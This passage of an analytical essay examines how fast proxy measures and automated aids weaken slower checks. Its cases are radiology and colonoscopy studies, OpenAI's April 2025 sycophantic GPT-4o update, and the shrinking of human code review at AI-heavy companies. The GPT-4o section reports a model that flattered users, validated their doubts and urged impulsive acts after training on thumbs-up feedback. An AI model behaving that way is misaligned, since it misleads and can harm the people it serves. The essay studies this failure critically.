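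For example, suppose that only one of two tasks is valuable, with d = (1, 0), and that the measure responds mainly to the other, with y = (0.1, 0.995). The cosine is 0.1. The best rate of pay is also 0.1, which achieves only 1% of the possible value. With no bonus, this worker does nothing, so the net value is zero. Above a rate of 0.2, the scheme does net harm. At a rate of 1, which an employer might choose by treating the measure as the value itself, the net value is −0.4, while a perfect measure would have produced 0.5. A weak measure is slightly better than none when the reward is small and much worse when it is large, just as a small reweighting step can help where a large one does harm.

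Baker's cosine depends on how an employee's score and true performance change when the employee changes what they do. This differs from the correlation between scores and performance, and data on existing behaviour may not reveal it. Budde adds that the formula holds only if the tasks are independent and equally hard. In one example, only one of two tasks is valuable, but the measure rewards both equally. Using this measure would achieve half the possible value if the tasks were independent, but it achieves three quarters if effort on each makes the other easier.

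Lower rewards do not fully solve the problem. *misaligned agents* (2026) finds that even under the best contract, managers put too many resources into whatever the company measures well. Stronger rewards for what the company measures poorly would encourage gaming, so the paper looks for a remedy in which manager the company chooses.

### Readers who get wrong advice

These models assume that people respond to pay. Automated advice can displace a person's own judgement even when people get no reward for following it. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors suggestions that are sometimes wrong.

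In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
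| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences are large, but they are between ratings made with wrong advice and ratings made with right advice, so they do not show that readers would have done better alone. If the rates in the table hold for the last 40 mammograms, inexperienced readers rated about 62% correctly and very experienced readers about 71%. The advice lowered a group's accuracy only if that group would have rated a higher percentage correctly without it.

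AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports a newer experiment by Yan Chen's group that measured unaided performance. Ten readers judged mammograms without help and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final analysis. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

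The readers did better with the tool on 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. They seem to have dismissed many of the false alarms while taking the absence of a mark as reassurance.

The overall effect on cancer detection depends on how often the tool misses a cancer. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test, or 35%. To make up for a 32-point loss on the missed cancers, readers would have to gain about 17 points on the cancers the tool found. If the tool missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points would be enough.

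Experience sometimes protects people from a misleading fast check. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI's false marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but very experienced readers still rated 63.3% as unremarkable. Warning people may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

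An aid can also improve one kind of accuracy while reducing another. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time for double-reading a mammogram from 21 to 13 seconds. Sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom readers cleared) rose by 28%. The set of mammograms contained a far higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. Whether such a change is a loss depends on how harmful missed cancers are compared with false alarms, and on how radiologists use the time they save.

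### People and AI across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

This is a demanding baseline. If a person alone is right 70% of the time, an AI system alone 90% and the two together 80%, the pair counts as a loss, even though the person has improved by 10 points. The average means that pairing a person with a system often loses some of the accuracy of whichever is better alone. It does not show that automated advice makes people less accurate than they would be unaided.

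The losses were mostly in decision tasks. MIT Sloan reports that combining people with AI was most promising when people outperformed the AI alone and when the task was to create something. People who are better than the system may find it easier to tell which suggestions to reject. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI systems than today's.

### After months of routine use

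Using an aid may also erode the skill people need when the aid is off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps, and they switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

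A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the AI was responsible. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, although the fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study counted 795 examinations before the change and 1,382 after it, including those with AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the extra growths missed may mostly have been less serious.

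Even if the AI did cause the fall, its total effect could be positive. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points while it was on. If the fall and this gain both applied at one centre, detection would improve overall as long as the AI was on for more than about 43% of examinations. This may be too optimistic, because the trials would exaggerate what the AI added if their doctors had already become worse at working without it.

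A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors used an AI system. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the system. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
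|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's adjusted estimate, 31% lower, is outside that range, but it is uncertain enough for the two results to be compatible. The two studies also used different AI systems and measures of detection. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Among the inexperienced doctors, the apparent improvement after AI nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. Three of the seven, who all started with below-average detection rates, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's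 overall rate.

People who learn with an aid may even benefit later. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

### Aids that leave the slower check in place

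The colonoscopy trials are the strongest evidence here that a fast aid can raise accuracy. Unlike the mammogram experiments, they used ordinary patients, so the AI made mistakes at its normal rate. Researchers who study wrong advice need many examples of it, and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases that Chen's group analysed. Such experiments can measure the harm from each mistake but not how often mistakes would occur in a clinic.

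The AI also added marks to the live video, but the doctor still had to examine the bowel and decide what to remove. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that the AI added 9 seconds per examination. By contrast, the mammogram readers who lost sensitivity in the timed study had cut their reading time by 38%. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks are so different, and because Chen's readers missed cancers even though they were free to inspect every image fully. People can pay less attention to a slower check even when it remains part of the procedure.

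According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that users should feel accountable for their own decisions. Another precaution would be to have readers record a judgement before they see the advice, which would also provide a measurement of their unaided accuracy.

In colonoscopy, the AI mainly helps doctors find very small polyps, and doctors using it also remove 39% more polyps of a type that rarely becomes cancer. Detection rates are themselves a fast signal for deaths from bowel cancer, and long-term studies have not yet established whether the additional detections prevent any deaths.

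## Records from AI development: a model release and code review

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and began to withdraw the update three days after it reached all users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

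OpenAI combines several reward signals to train such updates, including signals for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weight on each signal shapes the resulting model. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to the chatbot's memory.

The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

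A proxy used in training pushed the model towards flattery, and at release, fast measurements outweighed a slower check that had picked up signs of the problem.

### A reward that favoured agreement

OpenAI considers the thumbs signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal is fast because users click before they see the consequences of the answer. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise can click thumbs-up at once and learn a year later that the plan was bad.

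Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but harmless changes can add up. As a made-up example, suppose the main reward puts an honest answer 3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 1.2 points. Any one change leaves the honest answer 1.8 points ahead, and any two leave it 0.6 ahead. All three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.6, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

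Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, guesses that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

The thumbs signal cannot be the only source of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. One kind was already common in all the base models, before any training on preferences. Another, validating the user, rose sharply when developers trained the models to imitate example answers. Still, on one of the tests, every family ended more sycophantic than it began.

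These results are about the sources of sycophancy in general. The baseline for the April update is the previous version of GPT-4o, which was already somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for the same update without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

### Good metrics and uneasy testers

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test questions and checks its safety. It also runs A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the current version. In the slowest check, experienced staff spend time talking to the model.

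The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds details from current and former employees. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of the version that OpenAI later released and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that this version validated users and prolonged conversations too readily, and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In its own, milder account, OpenAI says that the testers were more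 concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

The favourable measurements were weaker evidence than their number suggested. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and good scores on the other checks had little bearing on it. The A/B tests used real conversations but counted thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of signal the model had just been trained to increase. A check that shares the training reward's errors will not detect the behaviour those errors produced. The testers' judgement was less precise, but it was independent of the training reward.

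Lambert estimates that OpenAI had around a hundred or more signals to look at before the release, and argues that researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. The risk of sycophancy was already known. Anthropic, another AI developer, had built a test for it in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preference often favoured a convincing sycophantic answer over an accurate one.

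One bad release doesn't prove that testers should always have the final say. Whether they should depends on how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI has not given that figure. Lambert notes that new models often seem slightly strange, and that this one may have been a better assistant for most purposes while failing at personal reflection and debate.

The harm is also hard to quantify. OpenAI evidently judged the update worse than the version before it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but we cannot use these cases to measure the effect of the April update. The update was in use for only a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and those included the version the company restored.

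### After the rollback

OpenAI promised several changes. It would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- treat problems of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

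In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the first days after the rollback, OpenAI had already promised broader tests and more ways for users to give feedback before a release.

OpenAI has kept at least part of the first promise. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published sycophancy results from a fixed test set and from early A/B tests. In the A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covered a later update, designed with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI created new tests for that update, including tests of emotional reliance on the chatbot, and published the results on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update went live.

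Outside measurements also show an improvement, though a smaller one than one might expect from those percentages. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and challenged users more, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Results through the API also changed quickly. An August version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and an October version showed roughly the reverse.

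The promise to block a launch over testers' doubts is much harder to verify. A company can publish its test scores, but a release it quietly abandons leaves little public trace. OpenAI also still had an incentive to follow usage figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

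### Code review at one company

OpenAI ran the slower check but overruled its result. In software development, a slower check can also disappear gradually, as automated review takes over work that people used to do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to the product. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

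The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The company coped mostly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
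| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, so the number that received a written human comment still rose, by roughly two thirds. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, as their share of all pull requests grew from 11% to 32%.

The available measures of quality changed little. Engineers merged 85% of pull requests, compared with 91% before, and a slightly smaller share of pull requests reversed earlier changes. He and colleagues also checked how often developers followed a merged change with a bug fix in the same code repository within 7 or 14 days. Developers did this more often after AI-written changes, but they also added new features more often, by almost the same margin. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and that they cannot rule out slower damage.

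### How much the AI reviewer would have to catch

He and colleagues don't report what share of faults either kind of reviewer catches. The calculation below uses assumed numbers to illustrate how good the AI reviewer would have to be. It is not a finding about the company.

Suppose a human reviewer catches 60% of the faults in a pull request and an AI reviewer catches a share a. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that neither kind of review is aimed at the riskier changes. If h is the share of pull requests with human review and m the share with AI review, the share of faults that escape is

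(1 − 0.6h) × (1 − m·a)

With the company's figures, the share of faults let through is 0.466 × (1 − 0.19a) before the change and 0.592 × (1 − 0.84a) after it, where a is the share of faults the AI reviewer catches. The two are equal when a is about 0.31, so the new arrangement lets fewer faults through than the old one if the AI reviewer catches more than about 31% of them.

Independence is a generous assumption, because people and AI reviewers may overlook the same things. Imagine that 60% of faults are visible, so that a human reviewer always catches them, and 40% are hidden, so that a human reviewer never does. The required catch rate then depends on how well the AI reviewer handles the hidden ones:

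| The AI reviewer's success with hidden faults | Share of all faults it must catch |
|---|---|
| Same as with visible faults | 31% |
| Half as good as with visible faults | 36% |
| None | 51% |

In the last case, the AI reviewer has to catch 85% of the visible faults for the company to catch as many faults as it used to. Even if the reviewer caught every visible fault, the company would catch only about two more faults in every hundred than before.

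An AI reviewer also needs to catch more faults if human review gets worse. The workload of each human reviewer at this company roughly doubled. If that cut the human catch rate from 60% to 50%, an AI reviewer with independent errors would need to catch about 42% of faults instead of 31%.

The AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. AI tools wrote about 90% of the company's pull requests by the end of the study, and in the earlier experiment on weak test suites, one model was much worse at spotting its own errors than those of a smaller model. However, a company that lets only its safest changes skip human review could manage with a weaker AI reviewer than these figures imply.

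Breaking even applies only to each pull request. If there are 3.1 times as many pull requests and each contains as many faults as before, 3.1 times as many faults would escape into the product as a whole, though the company would also have made about three times as many changes.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

A human review may also become less thorough while still counting as a review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public projects. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months.

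The reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comparing each person's earlier reviews with their later ones gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This second comparison probably describes a typical reviewer better, because a tenth of a typical reviewer's record is only one or two reviews. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

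Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The median wait for a review went up from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues. They favour the explanation that reviewers got used to approving agents' work and inspected it less closely.

Better code could produce the same pattern. The agents received updates during the study, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on and more reason to approve. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better code from that of reviewers' experience, and found that approval followed experience more closely than calendar date. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But neither comparison measures the quality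 of the agents' code, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

### Where human review has held up

Code review matters especially in AI research, because a fault in training code can affect every model built with it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Those companies' records are private, so Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI repositories from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026.

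In both periods, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable use of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. But people reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests from accounts that submit them in bulk, down from about 50% in early 2024, although the fall was smaller among repositories that were active throughout.

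Comments per thousand lines of code fell much further, to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted work and 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over far more code. If AI tools write longer code for the same task, the drop per line exaggerates how much attention per task fell.

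Other studies suggest that coverage depends heavily on the project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests received no review, and that AI alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. But in repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, 71% of the AI-written ones got a review, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. By their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests there and 31% of the human-written ones. The content of the reviews differed, since about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written work were instructions to an AI agent.

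Human review of agents' work has recovered in some public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards the 14% typical of human-written pull requests. Developers may have trusted the agents at first and then returned to their usual habits.

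Agarwal and colleagues warn that a reasonable change in definitions can reverse such results. For 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the one who had asked the agent to do it. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that counts as independent review, but less if it counts as authors checking their own work. The recovery is also compatible with the findings of Yu and colleagues, because more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes more superficial.

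### What these records cannot show

The company's stable revert rate is reassuring only if engineers still notice faults as reliably as before. The revert rate is a fast signal of quality, but it counts only faults that somebody found, traced to a particular change and chose to undo. Suppose 4% of merged changes are faulty and engineers revert half of those, so the revert rate is 2%. If the faulty share doubles to 8%, but engineers who know the code less well revert only a quarter of the faulty changes, the rate is still 2%. Less human review could cause both shifts. The revert rate also excludes faults that engineers fix with a new change, and code that works today but is hard to maintain.

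The merge rate has a similar weakness, since it can stay high either because the code is good or because reviewers have become lenient.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a slower check that can be run before faults appear. Independent auditors would select a piece of research work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the explanation was inadequate, the company would have to pause releases that depend on the work until someone understood it. If a quarter of all work would fail, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at an AI company, and people who understand code can still miss its faults.

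None of these studies removed human review at random. He et al. could compare developers before and after they adopted AI, but the shift in review happened across the whole company while its tools, models and workload were also changing. A company could learn more by randomly choosing which AI-reviewed changes skip human review, then counting serious faults in both groups for at least a year. It would also have to inspect a sample from each group thoroughly, because otherwise the count would include only the faults that someone happened to notice.
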